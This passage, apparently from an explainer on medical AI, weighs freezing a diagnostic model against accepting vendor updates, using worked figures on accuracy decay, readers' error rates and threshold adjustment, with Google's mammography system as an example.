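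Which choice is better depends on how fast the model decays. With version 1, each percentage point of accuracy lost adds about 0.28 points to the readers' error rate. Suppose accuracy falls by half a point a month. Over a year it goes from 90% to 84%, and the error rate rises from 4.8% to 6.5%, averaging 5.6%. In the previous section's example, version 2 averaged 4.2% over its first year. Updating is clearly better here, and it would be even if version 1 didn't decay and its error rate stayed at 4.8%.

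That changes if the vendor replaces every version after four months, because the readers never fully adjust and the error rate stays near 5.9%. Version 1 would then have to lose almost four points of accuracy before its error rate was that high, which takes about eight months at this pace. A hospital in that position would do better to skip some updates and take perhaps one a year, but it shouldn't put off an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

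These figures assume that readers keep accepting 30% of wrong flags as the cases change. As in the scarred-scan example, c can rise while accuracy holds steady, so a frozen model can be worse than its accuracy suggests.

Freezing also depends on the vendor, because the FDA's question about opting out of updates doesn't oblige manufacturers to offer the choice.

Instead of freezing or retraining the model, the vendor can sometimes change only the threshold. Raising it turns some "suspicious" flags into "clear" ones and changes nothing else. Every new mistake is a missed disease with a score between the old and new thresholds, so the vendor can tell readers exactly which scans to watch. For Google's mammography system in London, a new threshold was enough because the system could still rank women with cancer above women without it. If the ranking had got worse, no threshold would have restored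 the old accuracy, and the vendor would have had to retrain the model.
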